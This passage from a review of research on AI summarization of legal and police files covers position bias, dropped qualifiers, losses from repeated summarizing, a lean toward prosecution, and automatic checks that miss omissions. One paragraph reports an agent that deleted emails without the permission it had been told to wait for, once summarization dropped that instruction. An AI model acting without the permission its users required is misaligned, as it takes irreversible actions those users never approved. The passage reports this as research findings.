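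Elaraby and Litman found that models' summaries of court opinions drew disproportionately on sentences from the beginning and end, while experts' summaries did not. Coverage was lower when the important arguments came later in the opinion, but the correlations across all the cases were only −0.14 to −0.21, and a correlation of −0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in coverage between summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, the study of public opinion described earlier, reports no meaningful effect of order when 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarized short written opinions, although its introduction lists order bias among the findings. Position probably matters less when the texts are short and separate, and perhaps less for newer models, but no one seems to have tested old and new models on the same long files.

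Position bias has been hard to correct by changing how the model writes. Telling GPT-4o to focus on the documents in the middle made it more faithful to them on two collections, but on medical papers, telling it to focus on the top documents helped the middle ones more. Wan and colleagues also tried three more elaborate methods: summarizing each document separately and merging the results, updating a running summary one document at a time, and combining summaries of the same documents in every possible order. All three produced less faithful summaries than the plain prompt on every collection tested. The running summary tended either to stay close to the first document or to follow the last. These results are discouraging for case files, because merging partial summaries and keeping a running summary are the obvious ways to handle a file too long for a model to read at once.

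### What models treat as important

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, inferred what a model treats as important from what it drops as its summaries get shorter. They asked 13 models to summarize the same text in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. They also wrote questions that such texts usually answer, such as which condition a clinical trial treated, and measured how much of each answer remained in the summary at each length. A fact that remains in the 10-word summary is more salient to the model than one that appears only in the 200-word summary.

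Models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o summarized medical trial abstracts, sections of papers in astrophysics and language technology, and meeting transcripts. Summaries of the trial abstracts kept the topic and medical condition even at 10 words, but mostly included the study design and the statistical significance of the results only at 100 words or more. Each model was very consistent from one run to the next, and models from different companies made broadly similar choices. Running a second model over the same file may therefore recover less of what the first left out than one would hope.

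Trienes and colleagues asked 18 experts to rate how important each question was. The correlation between the experts' ratings and what the models kept averaged 0.24, compared with 0.22 for a program that picked sentences at random. The experts didn't agree closely with each other either, with correlations from 0.16 for astrophysics to 0.60 for meetings, so part of the mismatch reflects differences of opinion. But all three physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries implied a rating of 2.5.

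GPT-4o's summaries matched the experts less well (0.25) than those of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B (0.34), although GPT-4o fit more information into 200 words. A better model may thus fit more facts into the same space without choosing facts closer to what the reader wants.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to rate the questions directly, its ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the experts' ratings, about twice that of its summaries. An officer who asks a tool what matters in a robbery file could get a sensible answer that mentions alibis, and then a summary that leaves the alibi out. But the result also gives some reason to think that writing the priorities into the prompt would help, as Trienes and colleagues recommend.

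One of their results suggests that an unusual topic can make it into a summary if it is prominent in its own document. Only 26% of the trial abstracts reported adverse effects, yet the summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently. This is somewhat reassuring for tools that summarize witness statements one by one. It also seems to count against the claim that models drop rare facts, but each summary covered only one abstract, so the result doesn't show whether a model would keep a fact found in one document when summarizing it alongside a fact repeated in twenty.

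The summaries of the court opinions preserved conclusions better than the reasons for them. Elaraby and Litman gave each kind of argument a bias score, which rises as coverage falls and is adjusted for how common that kind of argument is. Conclusions had the lowest score for all but the two smallest of the eight models. Legal issues had the highest score for nearly all the models, although the adjustment raises the score of any uncommon kind of argument. If a model summarized a police file the same way, it might keep an officer's conclusion that an alibi was false but omit the reasons for it, which the defense would want to challenge.

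How much a summary loses also depends on what its reader needs to know. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, define the loss as

I(Y; H | z)

where H is the full record, z is the summary and Y is whatever the reader is trying to find out. The expression measures how much more the full record would reveal about Y to someone who has already read the summary. It is zero if the record would add nothing. For a detective, Y might be whether there is enough evidence to charge Reed, and for Reed's lawyer, where Reed was at eleven that night. A single summary can have almost no loss for one of them and a large loss for the other, even if nobody told the model to write for one side.

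### Qualifiers

If a witness says, "I think it was Danny, but it was dark and I only saw him from behind," a summary might read, "A witness identified Danny Reed as the robber." A count of the facts included might record the identification as covered, even though the summary omits the witness's doubts, which help Reed. Leaving out a qualifier also introduces an error, because the summary makes a stronger claim than the source.

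Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured a similar change in 4,900 summaries of scientific texts by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it dropped the limits on whom a finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with or without certain other treatments. Llama 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

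Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one, first when the prompt simply asked for a summary and then when it added "do not introduce any inaccuracies."

| Model | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
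| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude. Across all summaries of abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this. The confidence interval is wide, so the effect could be much smaller, and they tried only one wording of the request.

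They tested four other models with the plain prompt only. The number of broad conclusions was 19 for Claude 2, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41 for ChatGPT-4.5 and 51 for Llama 2 70B. The newer models were often worse than the older ones, as with ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3, though ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. All ten models are now out of date, so the rates are a poor guide to a tool that a police force might buy today. The results still show that a newer model doesn't necessarily keep qualifiers more reliably.

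Doctors did much better at the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee compared three models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that doctors had written for a journal digest. The doctors' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the doctors'.

Some of these changes, such as putting a witness's account in the present tense, matter little in a criminal case. But the most common change was dropping the limits on a claim, and those limits are often what makes a statement favorable to the defense. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that summaries keep the general pattern and first discard exact values, exceptions to rules and fine distinctions. An alibi can depend on such a detail. If a witness said Reed was at his sister's until midnight, that may rule him out as the robber,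 but a summary that says only that he was there "that evening" may not.

### Accounts that few sources give

In the study of public opinion, summaries underrepresented both people who felt they were in the minority and people whose opinions were statistically unusual. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. Based on examples, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* suggests that people who felt they were in the minority often wrote tentatively ("I'm not sure"), even when what they said was quite common. Those with statistically unusual opinions made points such as linking tariffs to conversations about race, but didn't think of themselves as a minority.

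If that is right, a summary may omit a witness statement because it is hesitant, as well as because nobody else says the same thing. Both reasons could apply to a frightened or confused witness who is the only person to contradict the police account. This is only a possibility, because the study doesn't test hesitancy separately from other differences.

The problem seems to persist in newer models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were among the best summarizers in the study overall, but they too represented self-described minorities less well. The summaries' average quality rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

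*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries could suppress minority views and still be very similar in meaning to summaries that included them. A test of overall similarity would therefore miss the difference. The paper also describes a method in which the model works out how common each opinion is before it writes the summary. This can improve coverage of minority opinions, but less reliably in small models, which may do the counting step poorly.

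Sometimes the instructions in a prompt exclude minority evidence. Belem and colleagues tested a prompt that asked only for points shared by several documents, reasoning that information from several sources is more trustworthy. In a case file, this would remove an alibi that appears in only one document, as would a search for corroborating passages, though the approach may be sensible for news. The models also weren't good at following the instruction. On average, a larger share of their output was wrong or irrelevant than when they summarized everything on the subtopic.

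The documents in that experiment never contradicted each other, so it can't show what happens when one witness says the robber was tall and five say he was short. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did study contradictions, but it tested what models remember from training, without any documents or search tools. Its test, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree. Some say, for instance, that Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27.

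Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave both for about 50%, and Claude Opus 4.8 for 44%. Larger models did much better than small ones, but the newest model in a family wasn't always the best. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both for only 45%, below GPT-5.5.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a large collection of web pages supported each account. When more documents contained the less common account, models were more likely to give both. When more documents contained the more common account, models were more likely to give only that one, largely because they were less likely to fail the question. This fits the idea that repetition decides which account a model produces. But a model that omits one of two birth dates when answering from memory might report both when given the two sources,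 so the result applies only indirectly to case files.

Some evidence suggests that repetition also makes information more likely to be included when the model has the text. Wang and colleagues found that summaries were more likely to keep instructions that had been stated several times in a session. If the same is true of facts, a summary is more likely to include a claim that appears in five officers' statements than an alibi that appears in one, regardless of which is true.

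Models might also summarize the same facts differently depending on the person described. Early research on fairness in summarization mostly examined whether summaries reflected the social and demographic groups in the source, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. That doesn't show whether a tool would keep an alibi from a man but drop the same alibi from a woman. To find out, researchers would have to change only the description of the person and compare the summaries, which none of the experiments above did.

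### Summaries of summaries

Suppose a detective's overview summarizes the interviews, a handover note summarizes the overview, and a charging report summarizes the note. If each summary independently has a 0.8 probability of keeping a given detail, the probability that the detail reaches the charging report is 0.8³, or about 51%. Later summaries can't restore a detail that an earlier one dropped. Jeong and colleagues make this point about programs that update a running summary without access to the original record, where a dropped detail returns only if it appears again in new material.

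The rounds are probably not independent, though. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in long programming tasks with four recent models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex. One set of tasks included three rules against cheating in the instructions, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

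If every round had kept each rule with the same independent probability of two-thirds, almost nothing would have been left after ten rounds:

3 × (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05 rules

In fact about one rule remained. After the first round, the average loss was only about 7% per round, probably because the first summary drops what the model treats as unimportant and leaves the kind of thing it tends to keep. The earlier calculation for a second summary of the robbery file used the same rates in both rounds, so its estimate of the further loss may be too high. But these summaries did not have to get shorter each time, whereas those in a chain of police summaries often would.

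A single round removed far more in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, where only 17% of the inserted instructions survived on average. Most of their tests used smaller models, and their instructions were asides in a long session, whereas the rules in the programming tasks were part of the original assignment. GPT-5.4-mini did better overall than the other models, but it kept anywhere from 7% to 98% of the instructions depending on the setting. A police force that tested such a tool on one kind of file could badly misjudge how it would do on another.

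Losing an instruction from a summary can change what an agent does. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but wait for permission before deleting any. It obeyed in all 100 sessions before they were compacted into summaries. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had kept the task of clearing the inbox but left out the instruction to wait. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in real programming sessions, where instructions about how to work or what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

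These rates are for instructions rather than evidence, so they can't be applied directly to an alibi. The pattern does resemble the way scientific summaries keep a main claim but drop its qualifiers. Repeated processing can also change what remains. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that small changes in wording and fact built up when models repeatedly reprocessed the same content, mainly by translating it back and forth. The same could happen to a police interview that one tool translates and another summarizes.

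Although the summaries left out rules, Salle and colleagues found that summarizing earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of the two models with the largest input limits among those they could test properly. Much of what the summaries dropped was still in the agent's files, which it could reopen when needed. The rules were only in the original instructions, but the agent could do the task without them. An officer can usually reopen the case file too, but may write a charging report that looks complete without needing the statement the summary left out.

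## Whether legal summaries and analyses favor the prosecution

The losses described so far can affect any fact that is rare, hedged or badly placed, whichever side it helps. A more serious complaint is that language models drop facts because they favor the accused. Only one study seems to have measured anything close to this, and it used court opinions. Several others found that models lean toward prosecution or guilt, but they mostly tested the advice models give rather than what their summaries leave out.

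In an invented case, Daniel Reed's sister says he was at her flat until midnight. An AI tool might omit her statement from its summary, mention it but dismiss it as the word of a relative, or recommend charging Reed. The first is an omission, the second is a matter of weight and the third is a recommendation, and each can happen without the others. For example, a tool could set out the alibi in full, weigh it sensibly and still recommend a charge because the other evidence is strong. Readers can use the alibi to challenge the tool's weighing or recommendation only if they can see it.

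### Summaries of Swiss court opinions

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, tested whether summaries change with the legal role of the person asking. They took 200 opinions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half of them in criminal cases and half in private disputes. OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B each summarized every opinion under four different prompts, which produced 1,600 summaries. The prompts for the criminal cases were:

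- No role: summarize the judgment.
- Judge: as an impartial judge, summarize the facts, then set out the legal arguments as syllogisms.
- Prosecutor: follow the same two steps as a prosecutor who must consider both incriminating and exculpatory facts.
- Defense attorney: set out the arguments that help a client in the defendant's position, the facts behind them, and answers to likely counterarguments.

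For comparison, Cho and colleagues used summaries of the same opinions that experts had written for a Swiss law blog. They scored every summary in four steps:

1. A language model lists the relevant facts in the opinion.
2. It labels each fact favorable, unfavorable or neutral to the defense.
3. It checks whether each fact appears in the summary.
4. A program calculates the coverage gap between favorable and unfavorable facts, as in the robbery example.

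Cho and colleagues repeated the steps for the court's legal reasoning. GPT-4o drew up the lists, and GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model each worked from them separately. These are the scores for the criminal cases, in percentage points, with standard deviations:

| Summary | Facts, GPT-4o | Facts, DeepSeek | Reasoning, GPT-4o | Reasoning, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | +4.7 ± 5.5 | +4.8 ± 8.2 | −4.4 ± 5.2 | −6.1 ± 4.9 |
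| Judge | +2.6 ± 2.2 | +3.0 ± 3.4 | −7.1 ± 3.9 | −9.7 ± 4.8 |
| Prosecutor | +0.1 ± 1.3 | +1.9 ± 3.9 | −9.3 ± 4.8 | −10.5 ± 5.7 |
| Defense attorney | +1.2 ± 2.2 | +4.1 ± 4.7 | −2.5 ± 7.3 | −3.6 ± 5.7 |
| Human-written blog | +1.2 ± 3.3 | +4.1 ± 6.7 | −3.7 ± 4.5 | −6.2 ± 4.5 |

The fact scores are all slightly positive, even for summaries written for a prosecutor. They would be negative if the models had dropped favorable facts more often than unfavorable ones. Summaries written for a defense attorney scored the same as those for a blog, and lower than those written for no particular reader.

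The standard deviations are often as large as the scores. They describe the spread across different versions of the measurement rather than across cases, so they show how much a score depends on the version used. In the private disputes, for example, summaries with no role favored the plaintiff by 3.2 points when scored with GPT-4o and disfavored the plaintiff by 4.0 when scored with DeepSeek. This difference of about seven points is larger than any fact score in the table.

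The reasoning scores are negative in every row and lowest for the prosecutor role, even though the prompt included an instruction to consider both sides. This looks more like a lean against the defense, although the human experts' summaries also show it, and the scores for summaries with no role are close to theirs. One likely explanation is that a summary of a judgment concentrates on the reasons for the outcome, and the prosecution won 57% of these cases. Comparing the cases it won with those it lost would test this.

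The prosecutor summaries still score four to six points below the blog. The judge summaries score fairly close to the prosecutor summaries, and both prompts asked for syllogisms, which lead step by step to the court's conclusion. The syllogism format may therefore explain the lower scores as much as the assigned role does.

Cho and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that models choose content to suit the role. They base this partly on the finding that the defense summaries contained fewer of the facts overall than the neutral ones, although o1's defense summaries were about twice as long as its summaries with no role. They also asked three people with Swiss legal training to read the summaries of ten cases, five of them criminal. These readers judged all of o1's defense summaries favorable to the defense, compared with fewer than 20% of its prosecutor summaries.

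Readers saw an obvious slant, although counting the facts showed almost none. They were presumably responding to the order, the tone and the choice of arguments, which would make the slant a matter of emphasis rather than omission. But these results come from only five criminal cases, and the readers agreed with each other only moderately.

A bigger limitation is that the study used court opinions rather than case files. As Cho and colleagues point out, a Swiss judgment records only facts that were undisputed or that one side had proved. If a court disbelieved an alibi, or the police never followed up a witness, the opinion may not mention it, so the study can't show whether a model would leave it out. Case files also lack the order that a judge gives an opinion. The study is decent evidence that these two models did not single out favorable facts when summarizing court opinions, but weak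 evidence about how they would handle police files.

### Memos written from police reports

Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, used material closer to a case file: real arrest reports from the police in Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City. They picked 20 at random, covering shoplifting, drug possession and possession with intent to sell. They then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's developer interface, for a legal memo on each case and a score for how strongly it favored filing charges. On the 100-point version of the scale, a score above 50 favors charges.

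The experiment was originally about race, so each report came in 30 versions, half with names common among Black men and half with names common among White men. Pulvino and colleagues also rewrote each report to add one legal flaw, which was minor in eight reports, moderate in four and severe in eight. A minor flaw might be a small procedural error, a moderate one could create reasonable doubt about part of the case, and a severe one undermined the whole case. They used four prompts, a short and a long one for a prosecutor and the same for a defense attorney. Running every combination 30 times produced over 140,000 memos.

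Race made almost no difference to the scores, but the average score favored prosecution in nearly every condition and was well above 70 for the original reports. The next table shows how many points each kind of flaw took off the score, calculated by adding up the coefficients in the article's statistical model.

| Prompt | Minor flaw | Moderate flaw | Severe flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, defense | −4.0 | −5.8 | −35.2 |
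| Long, prosecutor | −4.1 | −6.1 | −31.7 |
| Short, defense | −1.8 | −1.2 | −15.0 |
| Short, prosecutor | −2.5 | −2.6 | −27.7 |

This is the most convincing part of the study because it compares the same report with and without the flaw. A flaw that could create reasonable doubt should lower the score by more than six points, whatever the correct score is.

The high scores are harder to interpret because every report describes an arrest and no human prosecutors scored the same reports for comparison. Some of the recommendations to prosecute may be what an ordinary office would have done. The defense prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so high scores on those prompts are forecasts rather than advice. The short prompts used a scale from 0 to 10 and the long ones a scale from 0 to 100 with a defined midpoint, so comparisons between them are shaky.

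The memos include examples of all three problems in the Reed case. In one shoplifting case, the police report mentioned the defendants "paying for the items." A memo left this out and falsely listed leaving the store without paying as a weakness for the defense. In a drug case, a memo noted that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine, but this had little effect on the analysis, which still predicted that the prosecutor would file charges.

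A harsh recommendation does not necessarily mean that a model mishandled the evidence. The report of a student caught with a marijuana vape at school received an average score of 68.5, and the report of someone accused of shoplifting $13 worth of goods received 70.9. Many American prosecutors would drop such cases or send them to a diversion program. A model that recommends charges may be applying a stricter standard to petty crime.

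Pulvino and colleagues also searched the memos for mentions of legal problems, using a short list of words and phrases that included "unconstitutional," "misidentified," "footage" and "weak." The memos this identified had an average score of about 45, but 36% of them still recommended prosecution. The method could miss a memo that called a search "unlawful" and would count one that called the defense's position "weak," so it can't reliably measure how often the memos left out legal problems.

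Even so, some individual failures are serious. In one altered report, the police stopped a person only for handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched the person and found one or two grams of crack cocaine. The search was probably illegal, in which case a court might well exclude the drugs. The memo didn't mention this and recommended prosecution because of the "seriousness of the offense."

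Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the lean toward the prosecution comes from the training data, since police reports, charging documents and press releases probably far outnumber anything that defense lawyers publish. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also tested only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now several generations old. They expect newer models to have leanings of their own, but newer tests are needed to show whether those also favor the prosecution.

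### Cases that prosecutors dropped

Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models from early 2026 in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*. "LJP" stands for legal judgment prediction, in which a model reads the facts of a case and predicts the court's decision. These tests usually include only cases that went to court, and Chinese courts acquit fewer than one defendant in a thousand, so a model can score well without assessing whether the accused should be in court.

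Their test, PDP-Bench, instead uses 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors. Some are decisions to prosecute. In the rest, the prosecutor dropped the case because the evidence was insufficient, the conduct was not a crime, or the crime did not warrant punishment. The model reads the facts and a list of the evidence and predicts the decision.

Lu and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine how many cases of a given kind a model finds with how often it is right when it labels a case as that kind. Across seven models, the average was 0.90 for prosecutions and 0.48 for dropped cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on dropped cases, at 0.65, and scored 0.92 on prosecutions.

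F1 scores depend on how common each kind of case is, and most of the cases in PDP-Bench are prosecutions, so these results may not mean that the models lean heavily toward prosecution. When Lu and colleagues ran five models on a subset of 100 cases, 75 of which prosecutors had dropped, the pattern reversed. GPT-5.4, for instance, scored 0.84 on dropped cases and 0.68 on prosecutions.

The scores on the subset do make it possible to work out which way the models erred. Let *a* be the number of the 75 dropped cases in which a model chose prosecution, and *b* the number of the 25 prosecuted cases that it would have dropped. Then:

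accuracy = 1 − (a + b) / 100

F1 for prosecution = 2(25 − b) / (2(25 − b) + a + b)

GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 0.789 and an F1 score of 0.684 for prosecution, which gives *a* ≈ 19 and *b* ≈ 2. The same calculation for all five models, using the basic prompt, gives these approximate error rates:

| Model | Would prosecute a dropped case | Would drop a prosecuted case |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 9% |
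| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 21% | 10% |

All five models erred more often toward prosecution than away from it, though the difference for DeepSeek is small. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because there were only 25 prosecuted cases. The lean toward prosecution is enough to worry about, but it is much milder than it appears from the F1 scores for the full set.

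Much of it also has little to do with evidence. On the full set, the models were generally best at recognizing cases dropped for insufficient evidence, with a top score of 0.83. The top scores were 0.61 for cases dropped because the conduct was not a crime and 0.58 for cases dropped because the crime did not warrant punishment. Deciding that a crime isn't worth punishing depends more on knowing local practice than on reading the file carefully.

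Lu and colleagues describe three of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors, all recommendations to prosecute. In one, a livestock official had certified that a nephew's sheep farm qualified for a subsidy when it didn't. Prosecutors dropped the case because they couldn't prove that the official meant to take the money, and the only direct evidence on a related bribery allegation was the alleged briber's word. The model identified the same evidence but treated the official's part in the application as proof of intent.

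In another case, a driver who had caused a fatal crash surrendered to the police, compensated the victim's family and received their forgiveness. The model identified the surrender but treated the mitigating facts only as reasons for a lighter sentence, while the prosecutor treated them as grounds for not prosecuting. In the third, the model applied the wrong corruption law to a village officer. None of the three errors seems to have come from a missing fact, and an officer who read the model's reasoning could have found the point to dispute.

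### Verdicts on thin evidence

In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) asked models for verdicts in 3,412 real Korean criminal cases, including many acquittals. One prompt had the model break the case into elements, such as the act and the intent, and then work through three legal steps. With this prompt, GPT-4.1 mini returned a guilty verdict in 60% of the cases that had ended in acquittal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 77%.

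These rates are alarming, but Jeong and Lee stress that the account of the facts in a judgment tends to follow the prosecution's version, even when the court acquits. A model that reads such an account and answers "guilty" may just be reflecting the account it was given. A summary of a police file that omits the defense evidence is also one-sided, and it gives any model that reads it next little basis for questioning it.

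The lean also depends heavily on the prompt. On a set of Chinese cases in which the innocent ones were artificial, a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, made these errors:

| Prompt | Innocent cases judged guilty | Guilty cases judged innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 70% |
| Elements and three steps | 53% | 4% |

With a plain prompt, the model acquitted far too often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models have a fixed bias toward the prosecution, and a police force can't assume that the result of one test of a model will hold for every prompt its officers use.

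In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence itself by using a language model to write four versions of each of 270 Chinese cases. The first kept all the facts that supported the charge, the second was shorter but kept enough to support it, the third lacked something the charge required, and the fourth contained only the allegation. People with training in criminal law checked the versions. The model under test then had to say whether the facts in each one established the charge.

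When the evidence was insufficient, Qwen3-8B still accepted the charge in 85% of the versions from one collection of cases and 63% from the other. GLM-4-9B accepted it in 84% of those from the second collection. When the evidence was sufficient, both models rejected the charge less than 4% of the time. They were therefore far more likely to accept an unsupported charge than to reject a supported one. Shortening the text alone didn't cause these errors, because one of the shortened versions still had enough evidence. Both models are small, and larger ones might notice missing evidence more often.

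Wang, Tian and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training both models on thousands of pairs of nearly identical cases, in which one changed detail, such as self-defense, meant that the charge no longer held. The trained models got about 99% of new pairs right. But on the versions with insufficient evidence, they accepted the charge 94% to 97% of the time, more often than before training. A vendor could therefore truthfully report excellent results on a test for bias toward guilt while selling a tool that had become worse at detecting missing proof.

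Their own correction, which directly adjusts a small part of the model, did better. It reduced the rate of wrongly accepted charges to between 46% and 50%, but it wrongly rejected 8% to 19% of the well-supported ones.

### The missing test on criminal case files

No published study appears to have given a language model a real or realistic criminal investigation file and counted how many favorable and incriminating facts its summary kept. Calder and colleagues reason that an omission could make a weak case look strong or a strong case look weak. They also say that, once the defense has received the evidence, an omission could affect a lawyer's advice on whether to plead guilty. They support these claims with examples rather than measurements.

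The claim that models drop facts because those facts favor the defense is therefore unproven. It might still be true, but the robbery example showed that a coverage gap can arise for other reasons.

The closest test on real investigations covers accidents and breakdowns. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) uses 731 case files built from official reports on aviation, rail, shipping and chemical accidents and on vehicle defects, and from records of server failures. A typical file has 115 pieces of evidence. The model starts with a few of them and neutral titles for the rest. It can request more over as many as 15 turns, then either closes the case with a cause or leaves it open and lists what is missing.

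In 41 of the 64 test cases drawn from official reports, the investigators had never determined the cause. Gemini 3.8 Flash treated 17 of those 41 as solved. It named the right cause in 84% of all 64 cases, but 91% of its answers presented as established something that the evidence only suggested. One file concerned a small plane that hit trees after takeoff. An unsupervised test after the accident had found one weak cylinder, but the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini treated the case as solved, although it wrote that the reason for the cylinder's low compression could not be determined.

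Bi and colleagues also compared the effect of removing the evidence on which a conclusion rested with that of removing the same number of other items. Gemini's case-closing rate fell by only seven percentage points more when the crucial evidence was removed. For a much smaller model trained on examples of careful investigations, the difference was 26 points.

The study doesn't measure what summaries omit, but it helps interpret the other results because it involves an engine failure, with no defendant for a model to be biased against. Some of what looks like a bias toward guilt may be a general tendency to settle on the explanation the file suggests, which in a police file is usually that the suspect did it.

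## Why automatic checks pass summaries with facts missing

Few people have time to compare every AI summary with its source documents, so developers use software to check summaries. If a summary of Daniel Reed's file left out his sister's statement that he was at her flat until midnight, the software would probably not catch the omission, because many of these checks don't look for missing facts and the ones that do usually overlook them.

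Most research has gone into catching invented facts rather than missing ones, as Reiter's count of 2025 conference papers showed. In a collection of the field's papers from early 2024, only about five times as many mentioned hallucination as omission, so the neglect of omissions seems fairly recent. Word searches overstate the neglect somewhat, because they miss papers that discuss omissions under names such as "coverage" or "completeness."

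### What each kind of score measures

The oldest automatic checks count words. ROUGE, the best known, compares a summary with a reference summary that a person has written. In its simplest form:

ROUGE-1 recall = reference words that also appear in the summary / all words in the reference

This score does penalize omissions, but it counts every word equally. Suppose a reference summary of Reed's file has 200 words, including the ten-word sentence "His sister says he was at her flat until midnight." A summary that matches everything except that sentence still scores at least 95%. If the person who wrote the reference left out the alibi, omitting it doesn't lower a summary's score at all.

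Reference texts do leave things out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used language models to compare 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations they described. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. One collection averaged 10.7 per note, most commonly missing facts, and the other averaged 7.1. The true numbers may be lower because models did the counting.

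Newer checks compare the summary with its source. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. A common method finds the source sentence that best supports each summary sentence and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ e(dᵢ, sⱼ)

Here n is the number of sentences in the summary, and e(dᵢ, sⱼ) is the estimated probability that source sentence dᵢ implies summary sentence sⱼ. The average covers only sentences in the summary, so a source statement that the summary leaves out has no effect on the score.

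A question-answering check that writes questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the source can find invented facts. A check that writes questions from the source and looks for the answers in the summary can also find omissions, but only if it asks about the omitted fact, such as where Reed was that night.

Atomic-fact checks split the summary into single facts and look for support for each one. If *s* of the *n* facts have support:

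faithfulness = s / n

If s of a summary's n facts have support, removing a supported fact changes the faithfulness score from s / n to (s − 1) / (n − 1). If every fact has support, the score stays at 100%. If some don't, it falls by only (n − s) / (n(n − 1)). For a summary with 80 facts, of which 76 have support, removing the alibi lowers faithfulness from 95% to 94.94%. The summary still has four unsupported facts, because deleting a supported fact doesn't add an unsupported one.

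Deleting the alibi can even raise the score. If the checker wrongly counts it among the four unsupported facts, perhaps because five other documents contradict it, removing it raises faithfulness from 76/80 (95%) to 76/79 (96.2%). A developer who tunes a tool to maximize faithfulness could therefore reward it for leaving out disputed evidence.

Coverage does fall when a summary leaves out a fact, because it is measured against a list of facts that the summary should contain. That list is hard to get. An early method called Pyramid builds it from several people's summaries of the same source and weights each fact by how many of those summaries include it. If only one person in five mentioned the alibi, it would count a fifth as much as a fact that all five mentioned.

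Experts can also check by hand whether a summary includes the important facts. A language model could in principle do this instead, but Reiter didn't know how well that would work. Several studies have since tested it.

### Spotting a deleted line

The simplest way to test whether a model can notice missing text is to give it the complete text for comparison. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed 14 models a text and a copy with about 10% of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. An ordinary file-comparison program could do this perfectly. The texts were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, and each text and its copy together averaged about 5,000 tokens.

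These are some of the F1 scores, in percent, which count both missed lines and lines that the model wrongly listed as missing:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
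| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

Fu and colleagues also had three of the models look for lines that had been added. The models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code, and their scores for deleted lines were on average 56.9% lower. But the added lines came from Harry Potter books and would stand out in a poem, which probably explains part of the difference.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the calculation that language models use to relate each token to the others. The weight that one token gives to token i is

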